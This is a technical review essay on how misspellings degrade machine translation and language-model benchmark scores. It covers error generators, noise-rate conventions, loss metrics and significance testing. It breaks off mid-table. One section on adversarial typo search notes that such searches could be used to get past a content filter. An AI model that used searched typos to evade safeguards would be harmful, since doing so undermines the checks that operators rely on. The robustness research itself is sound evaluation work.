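None of the four error generators in "Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation" adds or removes a letter, and none takes pronunciation into account. The paper concludes that better artificial errors would need knowledge of pronunciation and grammar.

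The percentages are rough because they come from only 40 errors, and the true share of phonetic ones could easily be 20 or 50 per cent. The categories also overlap, since "gekrigt" sounds right but is missing a letter too. More than 32 per cent of the errors therefore have missing letters, which a program can produce without any information about German.

### Adding deletions and insertions

Karpukhin and colleagues showed that training on simple artificial noise can help with real misspellings after all. They used the same collection of talks and a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, fitted with a character reader similar to charCNN's. In training, each word had a 60 per cent chance of staying clean and a 10 per cent chance each of a deletion, an insertion, a substitution and a swap. The program made new errors on each pass through the text, so the system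 could not memorise a fixed set. Real misspellings appeared only in the test.

With as many natural errors as the lists allowed, the results were:

| Language | Words altered | Clean test | Natural errors, clean training | Natural errors, noisy training | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39% | 34.20 | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 54% | 39.61 | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
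| Czech | 25% | 27.48 | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

The noisy training changed the scores on clean text by less than one point in either direction.

To see which edits were responsible, they repeated the German experiment with one kind of edit at a time, and then with each kind left out:

| Edit | Training with this edit only | Training with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
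| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletions matter most. Training with only the other three edits raised the score by just 2.5 points over clean training. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that a missing or extra letter changes the distances between the remaining letters, so the system learns to recognise a word even when its parts have moved. The German sample also had many missing letters, which fits this result.

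The effects of the edits are not additive. Training on substitutions alone made the system slightly worse than clean training, but leaving them out of the full mixture lowered the score by three points. Part of the reason may be that training with a single type of edit changed only 10 per cent of the words, while the full mixture changed 40 per cent.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the absence of deletions and insertions. Their experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, because they never trained a system on substitutions and swaps alone. Their method also differed in other ways that could have helped. Belinkov and Bisk put noise in nearly every word they could and reused the same noisy text throughout, whereas the later system was trained on mostly clean words and constantly changing errors.

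The noisy training made no clear difference to the translation of Reddit comments in MTNT. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. Karpukhin and colleagues call this a preliminary finding and suggest that misspellings are only a small part of what makes such comments difficult to translate. Many of the odd spellings are also far from the standard form, such as "catho" for "catholique".

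A large gain on MTNT was unlikely because its English comments have only about two spelling errors per 100 words. When Karpukhin and colleagues misspelled a similar share of the words in the German talks (2.4 per cent), training on noisy text raised the score by only 0.2 BLEU.

### Unequal amounts of noise

In the tests by Belinkov and Bisk, keyboard substitutions affected every word, while natural errors affected only about 40 per cent. We therefore can't determine from the scores of 6.40 and 14.02 which kind of error is worse.

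The difference in the amount of misspelling is even larger than it looks, because BLEU rewards runs of up to four correct words. Misspelling 40 per cent of the words in the German text at random leaves about 13 per cent of four-word runs intact (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), while misspelling every word leaves none. The natural errors also left most of the longer German words unchanged.

An obvious correction is to divide the loss by the percentage of words altered. Karpukhin and colleagues tested their clean-trained systems at several noise rates, so their figures show how well this works:

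| Language | Words altered | BLEU lost | Loss per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.44% | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| German | 9.72% | 6.27 | 0.65 |
| German | 39.36% | 21.71 | 0.55 |
| French | 3.32% | 2.27 | 0.68 |
| French | 13.47% | 9.13 | 0.68 |
| French | 53.74% | 28.13 | 0.52 |
| Czech | 1.56% | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Czech | 6.14% | 3.17 | 0.52 |
| Czech | 24.53% | 10.84 | 0.44 |

Within each language the loss per point is fairly steady, though it is always smallest at the highest rate. The same sum for charCNN on German gives:

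| Noise | Words altered | BLEU lost | Loss per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 40% | 20.77 | 0.52 |
| Full scramble | 100% | 33.77 | 0.34 |
| Keyboard substitution | 100% | 28.39 | 0.28 |

The figure for natural errors is reassuringly close to the one from the later German system. But the table now shows a natural misspelling as almost twice as harmful as a keyboard slip, and more harmful than a full scramble. That can't be right, because a full scramble destroyed nearly the whole translation.

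BLEU can't fall below zero, so dividing the loss by the error rate makes any noise that brings the score close to zero look less harmful than it is. Starting from 34.79, a loss of 0.52 per percentage point of misspelled words would bring the score to zero once about two thirds of the words were misspelled. Noise that affects every word can lower the score by at most 34.79 ÷ 100, or about 0.35 per percentage point, however severe it is.

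To compare two kinds of error fairly, a tester has to alter the same share of words with each, and keep that share low enough for the scores to stay well above zero. Belinkov and Bisk plotted scores against the share of words altered, but they left keyboard substitutions out of that chart. So their results don't show whether a keyboard substitution does more or less harm than a natural error.

The swaps and middle scrambles are easier to compare because both apply to words of at least four letters. In French, charCNN scored 10.52 with swaps and 9.71 with middle scrambles. In Czech, it scored 6.56 and 6.67. Moving more letters within the same words therefore made little difference. However, the low scores may hide a real gap, and a random shuffle can leave a short word unchanged.

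### Does the mixture of errors matter?

Náplava and colleagues compared different mixtures of errors at equal rates. They used KaziText's profiles of different groups of writers to alter up to 30 per cent of the words. They then tested how well systems trained on clean text could translate, recognise names and analyse grammar.

Scores fell roughly linearly as errors increased, and the decline was similar across groups of writers. Czech pupils and foreign learners of Czech, for instance, make different mixtures of errors, but at the same error rate the two mixtures harmed translation about equally. Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise in a text matters far more than the kinds of error. Since the learners made about four times as many errors as the pupils, testing with the wrong error rate will usually distort the results more than testing with the wrong mixture.

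This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that training on one kind of error didn't help with another, because the two experiments varied different things. KaziText's mixtures all come from real corrections, and each contains a range of ordinary mistakes. Making spelling errors a little more common and capitalisation errors a little rarer is a much smaller change than going from missing letters to full scrambles.

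Training also changes how much the type of error matters. A system trained only on clean text hasn't learned to handle any of them. One trained on full scrambles handles those very well but other errors still badly, so its score depends heavily on which noise the tester picks. It can therefore be true both that the mixture of errors matters little for a clean-trained system facing ordinary errors, and that it matters a great deal when a developer chooses noise for training.

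Náplava and colleagues found exceptions even for systems trained on clean text. Lowercasing a whole text reduced scores for finding names by more than 30 points in English and Czech, but by only nine in German. German capitalises all its nouns, so a capital letter is a weaker sign of a name than in English or Czech. Removing every accent from Czech text lowered translation scores by about 10 BLEU.

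They also tested translation on their corpus of real Czech sentences from reverso.net, in both the original and the corrected versions:

| System | Original sentences | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean text and KaziText errors | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with an automatic corrector | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Errors lowered the score of the system trained on clean text by 7.6 BLEU, and training with KaziText recovered 3.7 of those points on the original sentences. This is better evidence than a test with injected misspellings, because people made these errors in these sentences. It shows that artificial noise can prepare a system for real errors if the noise is varied enough. However, the result covers only one language pair, and KaziText's errors include grammar and punctuation as well as spelling.

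### MulTypo against Wikipedia errors

Zhao and colleagues compared artificial and real errors on a recent language model, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters. They used real misspellings from WikiTypo and typos from two programs, MulTypo and the plain generator that ignores the keyboard layout. Each method had a nominal rate of 10, 40 or 70 per cent. The scores at 70 per cent, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi where the benchmark covers them, were:

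| Benchmark | Plain generator | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 40.67 | 38.80 | 43.20 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 56.20 | 52.65 | 61.85 |
| MMMLU (exam questions) | 30.62 | 30.45 | 31.27 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 12.00 | 16.40 | 38.80 |
| Flores200 (translation) | 24.21 | 22.47 | 29.68 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, MulTypo's typos were usually the easiest for the model to cope with, while the real errors in WikiTypo and the crude artificial ones from the plain generator were about equally hard. Across the five benchmarks and three rates, the model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of 15 comparisons. It scored lowest with the plain generator in seven and with WikiTypo in another seven. Zhao and colleagues write that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two, but this was true in only two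 comparisons.

MulTypo's lead over the plain generator was 27 points on MGSM and less than six on every other benchmark. One possible reason is that MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. If the other methods altered them, some answers marked wrong may have been correct for the altered problems.

Zhao and colleagues describe this protection only for MulTypo. They say the plain generator makes the same edits without regard to the keyboard, but they don't say whether it skips numbers. Users can turn the protection on or off in the software they released, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, so a plain generator adapted from the same code could have either skipped numbers or edited them.

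WikiTypo probably changes some numbers. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues don't mention excluding digits or number words from their collection. When they put its typos into the English part of XNLI, a grammar program labelled 155 of the affected words as numerals. That was less than one per cent of the replacements, but numbers are far more common in mathematics problems than in XNLI's ordinary sentences.

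If a method had even a 30 per cent chance of changing each number, only about a third of problems with three numbers would keep all of them unchanged. Until someone repeats the comparison with numbers protected in all three methods, the MGSM scores are poor evidence that realistic typos are easier to read.

The rates weren't necessarily equal either. MulTypo's rate counts typos, and two can fall in the same word. With WikiTypo, a program can only replace words in the collection, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many it replaced. MulTypo also never changes a word's first letter, which may make its typos easier for a model to read, as it does for people.

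A second comparison, without WikiTypo, used Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba. The plain generator lowered scores significantly more than MulTypo did on MGSM and Belebele at all three rates, and on translation only at the highest rate. The two did not differ significantly on XNLI or MMMLU at any rate. Number changes could again account for part of the MGSM gap, but they are a less obvious explanation for Belebele, which tests reading comprehension of short passages.

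### Real words, familiar typos and changed meanings

Real-word errors are one likely reason why natural noise is harder for models to handle than a missing letter. An error generator mostly produces strings that aren't words, such as "bokts", which are at least recognizable as errors. Someone who confuses two French homophones writes a correctly spelled word, so the spelling doesn't reveal the mistake.

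Belinkov and Bisk tried correcting their natural errors before translation. They put the text through Google's spelling checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and translated the result with Google Translate:

| Language | Clean text | Natural errors | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

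The checker should have recovered much more if most of the errors had been obvious non-words with one likely correction. In Czech it often offered a long list of inflected forms, and taking the top one made the results worse. In French, real-word errors are a plausible cause, since they make up about half of the spelling corrections in the Wikipedia collection used to build the error list. They may also help explain why noisy training regained only 28 per cent of the loss in French and 50 per cent in German. But none of these experiments measured the effects of real-word errors and non-words separately. A tester could do so by splitting the error list into these two types and inserting each at the same rate.

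Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that models cope better with MulTypo's typos because similar ones occur in their training text. Exposure can help, as the German system showed after seeing each misspelling hundreds of times. But if familiarity were the main cause of the differences, Wikipedia editors' own errors should be at least as easy as a program's imitations, and the model scored higher with MulTypo than with WikiTypo in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

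Nobody in these studies counted how often a given typo appears in a model's training data, so it is still mostly a guess that familiarity explains the different results. One way to test this would be to compare how a model handles a common misspelling such as "recieve" and a rare one such as "recevie". Both swap two neighbouring letters inside the word, so the type of edit would hardly explain a large difference between them.

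WikiTypo may be difficult partly because some of its substitutions change the meaning of the text. Zhao and colleagues note that it includes pairs of words with different meanings. In a Hindi example from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, the word for "and" becomes a form of the verb "to keep". If a model translates the altered word faithfully, its translation matches the reference less closely and scores lower. Translation is also the only benchmark where WikiTypo produced the lowest score at all three rates, although the three methods were almost level at 10 per cent. Finding out how many pairs change the meaning would require checking a sample by hand.

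The amount of noise is the cause with the strongest evidence. Misspelling more of the German words, with errors from the same list, lowered one system's score from 32.73 to 12.49. The type of edit has the next strongest evidence, mainly from the experiments with deletions. Real-word errors and changes of meaning very probably make some collections of natural errors harder, but no one has measured by how much, and the evidence for familiarity is weaker still.

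To compare the two kinds of error directly, a tester would misspell the same words in the same sentences twice, once with a recorded error and once with an artificial error of the same edit distance. The tester would leave numbers unchanged and exclude pairs in which either error changes the meaning. Any difference in scores would then come from the errors themselves, and the tester could repeat the comparison for errors that produce real words and for common misspellings.

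## Setting the noise rate and scoring the loss

Two tests with a reported noise rate of 30 per cent can contain very different amounts of noise, because researchers apply the percentage to different things.

### What the percentage counts

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) use a setting called "30-Typo" in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, a later version of their paper on invisible characters. Their program picks 30 per cent of the eligible words and makes four edits in each (a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion), which averages 1.2 edits per eligible word. MulTypo's rate is the number of typos per word, so 30 per cent means 0.3 typos per word.

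The two programs also start from different sets of words. Zhuo and colleagues count only words of three or more characters that consist entirely of English letters. In the first sentence of the robe problem, that leaves 11 of the 14 words:

| Setting | Words counted | Edits in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 30-Typo | 11 | 12 (four in each of three words) |
| MulTypo at 30% | 14 | 4 |
| MulTypo at 10% | 14 | 1 |

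The number of edits applied can also overstate the damage to a word. In one of Zhuo and colleagues' examples, "world" becomes "w0adl". The program could produce this in four edits by deleting the "r", replacing the "o" with a zero, swapping the last two letters and inserting an "a". But deleting the "r" and inserting an "a" in its place amounts to one substitution, so the result is only three edits from the original.

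Other researchers use smaller units than words. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, set the probability that their program changes each character. If that probability is 10 per cent, about 41 per cent of five-letter words and 65 per cent of ten-letter words are misspelled. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* applies its rate to subword tokens that contain at least one letter. Tokenizers split the same text differently, so two models could get different amounts of noise at the same setting.

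A tester should therefore report:

- the share of all words that the program actually altered
- the kind and number of edits in each altered word
- the rule for which words were eligible
- the protected strings
- the number of random seeds, and how much the score varied between them

For example, a paper could write, "We replaced one letter with a neighbouring key's letter in 10 per cent of eligible words, which had to have at least three letters. We left numbers, names and negations unchanged. This altered 6.8 per cent of all words. We ran three seeds, and their scores were within 0.4 points of each other."

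### A realistic rate or a rising series

A test meant to predict how well a system will work for its users needs a noise rate close to theirs, but realistic noise often lowers scores only slightly. At the rate of MTNT's Reddit comments, a 50-word problem has about one typo, and the resulting drop may be too small to detect with 1,000 questions.

Raising the noise rate in steps, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, produces larger losses and shows how they grow. Where performance declines in a roughly straight line, as Náplava and colleagues found, a tester can estimate the loss at a low rate from measurements at higher ones.

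However, the curve has to come from the model being tested. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that models with very different designs decline along nearly the same curve when the noise affects whole words, for instance by dropping them, but along different curves when it affects characters.

I would test at several increasing noise rates, including the realistic one, and check at each rate that people can still read the text.

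### The question or the instructions

Most spelling-noise tests garble the question and leave the instructions clean, but Schmidtová and colleagues misspelled only the instructions. They asked six models to translate between three language pairs, with requests such as "Tranzlate dhiss from", and left the language names and the sentence to be translated intact.

Scores fell as the misspellings increased, although the translations themselves usually changed little. The models more often added explanations, repeated the original sentence or answered in the wrong language. A person could still find the translation in many of these answers, but automatic scoring counts the extra text as an error.

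The models often produced valid translations even when well over half the characters in a request had been replaced, making it illegible to people. They could probably infer the task from the language names and the sentence to be translated. The choice among four clean versions of the request affected the scores more than most realistic errors did.

Garbled instructions mainly test whether a model recognises the task and follows the required format. Real users misspell both the instructions and the question, so a tester may want to garble both together, but should also garble each separately. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a low score means the model misread the question or gave the right answer in a form the scorer rejects.

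### Absolute loss, relative drop and slope

The absolute loss is the clean score minus the noisy score. The relative drop divides that loss by the clean score:

relative drop = (clean score − noisy score) ÷ clean score

These two measures can rank models differently. Zhao and colleagues give noisy scores and relative drops for three sizes of Gemma 3 at a typo rate of 10 per cent, averaged over their benchmarks and languages. Working back from those figures gives the approximate clean scores and absolute losses:

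| Gemma 3 model | Clean score | Noisy score | Absolute loss | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23.82 | 21.46 | 2.36 | 9.9% |
| Medium | 51.43 | 48.50 | 2.93 | 5.7% |
| Large | 61.38 | 59.11 | 2.27 | 3.7% |

The medium model lost the most points, but the small one had by far the largest relative drop. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the relative drops that larger models are more robust, although the smallest and largest Gemma models lost almost the same number of points.

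The absolute loss is more useful to someone deploying a model, because it gives the number of extra failures per 100 questions. The relative drop is better for studying how well a model reads noisy text, since noise can't lower its score on questions it already gets wrong when they are clean.

The relative drop can understate the damage to a model that scores close to chance. XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 33 per cent right. If a model falls from 36 to 34 per cent, its relative drop is under 6 per cent, but it has lost two of its three points above chance. Subtracting the chance score from the clean score before dividing corrects this, though the result is unreliable when so few points are left. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) avoids the problem by focusing on the 28 of its 41 models that scored above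 30 per cent on clean text.

When scores are very high, a small relative drop can mean a large increase in errors. A model that falls from 99 to 97 per cent has a relative drop of only 2 per cent, but it makes three times as many errors. If a paper reports both the clean and the noisy score, readers can work out whichever measure they need.

The slope summarises a whole series of noise rates. The tester fits a straight line through the losses, starting from zero because there is no loss without noise. If r is the noise rate and L is the loss at that rate, the line that fits best by least squares has this slope:

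slope = sum of (r × L) ÷ sum of r²

Suppose a model loses 4 points when a quarter of the words have typos, 9 when half do and 20 when all do. The slope of the fitted line is (1 + 4.5 + 20) ÷ (0.0625 + 0.25 + 1), or 19.4 points, which is the loss the line predicts when every word has a typo.

With noise in a quarter of the words, the same line predicts a loss of 4.9 points, but the model lost only 4. The fit depends mostly on the highest rates, because each result counts in proportion to the square of its rate. If the losses don't lie on a straight line, a slope can therefore be a poor estimate of the loss from light, realistic noise.

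### Telling a loss from chance

A small loss can come from an unlucky choice of questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, once in clean form and once with typos:

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong on clean text | 20 | 80 |

A model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right on clean text and 875 with typos has lost 2.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for the standard error, which measures how much a result would vary if the tester drew new questions. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result.

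If the two runs had used unrelated questions, the standard error of the loss would be 1.41 points and the interval would run from −0.3 to 5.3. That interval includes zero, so the result would be consistent with the typos having no effect.

But both runs use the same questions, so the tester can make a paired comparison, subtracting the noisy result from the clean one for each question. That gives 1 for each of the 45 questions lost, −1 for each of the 20 gained, and 0 for the other 935. The standard error of the average difference is √((0.065 − 0.025²)/1,000), or 0.80 points, where 0.065 is the share of questions whose result changed. The interval now runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

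A related method, the exact one-sided McNemar test, uses only the 65 questions whose result changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses it to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it worse, and the calculation is the same for typos. If the typos had no effect, each of the 65 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the probability of at least 45 losses would be about 0.13 per cent.

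A half-point loss is much harder to detect. Even if only 25 results changed, with 15 lost and 10 gained, the interval would run from −0.5 to 1.5 points.

Without confidence intervals, readers can easily mistake a chance difference for a real effect. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test on French questions, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 lost less accuracy with many keyboard typos than with few. More typos are unlikely to help, and the model also gave the correct answers a lower probability on average, which suggests that the improvement in accuracy was due to chance.

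A tester should also repeat the test with different random seeds. Lee and Lee generated their Korean benchmark three times. Each model's average over all 25 conditions moved by at most 0.07 points, and the largest difference in any single condition was 0.57 points. The figures suggest that where the typos fell had little effect on the scores, but all three versions used the same questions, so the figures don't show how much the scores would change with new ones.

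Three noisy copies of 1,000 questions aren't equivalent to 3,000 independent questions, since a hard problem tends to be hard in every copy. Miller found a similar effect in MGSM, where grouping the translations of each problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Repeated runs still help, but only up to a limit. In an example where Miller spreads the difficulty of the questions evenly, answering each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering it four times halves it. Repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeated typo placements would have a limit for the same reason, though a different one.

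One way to handle repeated copies is the bootstrap. The tester draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping all the copies of a question together. The tester then calculates the loss for this sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question aren't independent. The method also works for relative drops and slopes, which have no equally simple formula.

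### An example from 2024

Peters and Martins compared translation systems at a series of increasing noise rates. Their results, posted in 2024, are too old to be a good guide to current models, but the experiment shows how the choices of noise rate and scoring method fit together.

They altered between 10 and 100 per cent of the words, with one edit in each, and ran a separate series for each kind of edit. They tested four systems: OPUS, a family of small models that each translate one pair of languages; NLLB, a translation model that covers 202 languages; Tower, a language model trained further for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For English to German, the clean COMET scores and the fitted losses with every word altered were:

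| System | Clean score | Swap | Deletion | Doubled letter | Keyboard substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | 73.61 | 69.40 | 56.35 | 74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | 22.45 | 22.13 | 3.73 | 26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | 19.42 | 18.42 | 3.21 | 28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | 3.89 | 6.59 | 1.14 | 8.19 |

The clean scores are within four points of each other, but with swapped letters OPUS lost 19 times as much as GPT-3.5, a gap that could hardly have been predicted from the clean scores. GPT-3.5 also did better with swaps than with keyboard substitutions, as people do, while OPUS did almost equally badly with both.

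GPT-3.5 was not this robust in every language. From Korean to English, its fitted loss for swaps was 20.89 points, close to NLLB's 22.89.

Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, although the English-to-German OPUS model has only 74 million parameters and the NLLB model has 3.3 billion. Peters and Martins tried more models on English to French. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters declined much like the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual model of similar size, declined nearly as much as OPUS. They leave the cause open.

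COMET also takes the source sentence as input, and Peters and Martins always gave it the clean version, even when the system had translated the misspelled one. Typos in COMET's input could have changed the score directly, as well as through their effect on the translation. The clean source is also what the writer meant to say, so it is the right standard for judging whether the translation is faithful.

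They then turned to real online text. On the Reddit comments in MTNT, the COMET scores were:

| System | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 80.07 |
| OPUS, trained further on MTNT | 79.37 | 81.67 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 80.70 |
| NLLB, trained further on MTNT | 80.85 | 82.60 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 82.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 84.72 |

OPUS again did worst and GPT-3.5 best, but spelling probably explains only part of the gap. From English to French, the fitted losses for swaps were 71.02 points for OPUS and 4.46 for GPT-3.5. At MTNT's rate of about 2.2 misspellings per 100 words, OPUS would lose 1.5 points and GPT-3.5 would lose 0.1, which would widen the gap between them by 1.4 points. The gap actually widened by 2.7 points, from 1.1 on the clean test sentences to 3.8 on MTNT. This estimate is rough because it assumes that real misspellings do as much harm as swaps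 and that losses rise linearly with the noise rate.

MultiLexNorm has no human translations, so Peters and Martins had each system translate both the original and the corrected version of each social media post, and scored the results in three ways. Faux-BLEU and faux-COMET treat the system's own translation of the corrected post as the reference and measure how closely its translation of the original post matches it. The third measure uses a program that estimates translation quality (QE) without a reference:

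ΔQE = QE(clean source, translation of clean post) − QE(clean source, translation of noisy post)

A ΔQE near zero means that the errors hardly affected the estimated quality. From English to German, the results were:

| System | Faux-BLEU | Faux-COMET | ΔQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 82.1 | 81.81 | 6.54 |
| NLLB | 86.1 | 86.86 | 2.73 |
| Tower | 87.3 | 88.65 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.1 | 88.45 | 1.15 |

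GPT-3.5 had the lowest ΔQE in all four translation directions tested, and OPUS had the highest. I trust ΔQE more than the two faux measures, which measure consistency, not quality. A system that produced the same bad translation for the clean and noisy text would get a perfect score, while one that produced two good but differently worded translations would lose points. ΔQE avoids this problem, but it relies on another model's estimate of quality.

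### Average loss and worst-case loss

All the losses so far are averages over randomly placed typos. Another kind of test searches for the typos that do the most harm. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an early example, tested a program that sorted news articles into four subjects. Its method uses the program's internal calculations to estimate which character changes would most increase the program's error, then looks for a combination that makes it misclassify the article. Changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to move an article about Soweto's hundredth birthday from world news to science and technology.

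HotFlip could change up to 10 per cent of an article's characters, but on average it needed to change only about 4 per cent to make the program assign the wrong subject. The changes hardly affected people sorting the same kind of articles, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5 to 85.7 per cent.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their method picks out influential words, tries various typing slips in them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability that the model will decline to answer. It then repeats the process for the next typo. They compared this with placing the same number of typos at random. The results on GSM8K, in per cent, were:

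| Model | Clean | Four random typos | Four searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |

Random typos made little difference to Gemma and Vicuna, but typos chosen by a search lowered all three models' scores by at least ten points. The search often chose to misspell words such as "many", "two" and "total", so some of the edits may have made a problem harder for people too. Gan and colleagues didn't test this on readers.

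A model can have a small average loss and a very large worst-case loss. Suppose a question allows 500 different single typos, and five of them lead the model to a wrong answer. A random typo causes an error 1 per cent of the time, but a search through all 500 will always find one of the five.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested both random noise and deliberately harmful typos on Laya, a model that chooses between options such as the possible purposes of a user's request. Random noise, mostly typos, lowered the accuracy of a version trained for this task by between 2.4 and 5.7 points. When they searched for harmful typos in 200 Portuguese requests, a single typo changed the model's choice in 27.5 per cent of them, and three typos changed it in 77.5 per cent. The model's confidence did not predict these changes, since the choices that changed had a median probability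 of 0.9999 before the typos were added. In one English example, leaving an "e" out of "open temperature" changed the choice from a weather query to playing music.

The average loss measures how often accidental typos cause errors. The worst case is needed to tell whether someone could cause an error by trying many misspellings, for instance to get past a content filter.

A search may also miss the worst typos, especially if it used another model, so the loss it finds is only a lower limit on the worst case. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 GSM8K questions with typos chosen to harm Mistral, and GPT-4's score fell from 88 to 81 per cent with eight typos. They conclude that typos have a negligible influence on models that understand text as well as people do. But they never searched for typos that harm GPT-4, so its worst-case loss could have been much larger.

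## Finding out why a score fell

A typo changes the letters of a word and also the tokens that the model receives. If a score falls, either change could be responsible, and the score alone doesn't show which. Three extra runs can help to separate the causes:

- Give the model correctly spelled text cut into unusual tokens. The letters are all correct, so any loss comes from the tokens.
- Correct the noisy text before the model sees it. If the score recovers, the noisy text contained enough information and the model had failed to use it.
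- Tell the model to write the text out in normal spelling before it answers. If the score rises, the model could work out more of the words than its earlier answers suggested.

Zhuo and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, ran the token and rewriting checks on GSM8K.

### Correct spelling in unusual tokens

A tokenizer always splits "bolts" the same way. But its vocabulary also contains shorter pieces, including single letters, so a tester can bypass the tokenizer and give the model "b / o / l / t / s", which changes the tokens but not the text.

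Zhuo and colleagues did this to every character of the GSM8K problems. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 |
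| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 34.9 |

Qwen3-30B lost 2.7 points when all its tokens were broken into single characters. It lost 45.9 points when 30 per cent of the eligible words had four typos each, so broken tokens can explain very little of that loss. They may explain much more in a small model, since Qwen3-0.6B lost 41.8 points to the same typos, not much more than it lost to single-character tokens.

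Typos usually break a word into a few fragments rather than single letters. To imitate this, Zhuo and colleagues cut each correctly spelled word at a random point and tokenized the two parts separately. "Apple" might then become "app / l / e". Qwen3-30B scored 93.5 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.2 per cent, each within a point of its normal score.

These runs may understate how much tokenization hurts performance on misspelled text, because every token in them contains only correct letters. In another experiment, Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter A after every character. Qwen3-30B got 3.2 per cent of the problems right, far fewer than when they inserted two As. The tokenizer had often joined an A and a real letter into one token. When they made every character a separate token, this odd result disappeared.

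A tester could use this method by running the misspelled text twice, once with normal tokens and once with one token per character. A higher score in the second run would suggest that the original drop came partly from tokens that mix right and wrong letters.

Not every model loses as little as Qwen3-30B. *Broken Tokens?* also tested models on GSM8K with one token per character. Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.5 points, Llama 3.1 8B lost 16.0, and OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, lost 35.8, falling from 73.9 to 38.1 per cent.

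Changing how text is split into tokens can lower scores more in other languages than in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages. When each character was its own token, the average relative drop in score was 41 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 21 per cent for Gemma 3 12B and 16 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Drops tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into more pieces, and English was comparatively stable. Ghosh and Jyothi also split the instructions and answer choices this way, which may have added to the losses. Even so, a tester working in Hindi or Turkish shouldn't assume that tokens matter as little as they do for a large model in English.

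The type of training also matters. In *Broken Tokens?*, Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated 92 per cent of words that had been split into unusual tokens. But when it had to choose between a misspelling and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, it identified the misspelling only 56 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The model apparently recognises the correctly spelled word but takes it for a misspelling.

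An earlier version of the same model, not yet trained to follow instructions, repeated the words almost as well. But models at that stage of training often continued such text with nonsense like "I aam glade tio hear", apparently imitating what they treated as misspellings. A low score from such a model could therefore mean that it understood the question but answered in the same garbled style.

### Scrambled letters and lost letters

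Zhuo and colleagues also compared full scrambles with typos. Neither changed the numerals. With every eligible word altered, the GSM8K scores were:

| Model | Clean | Full scramble | Four typos per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 90.4% | 16.0% |
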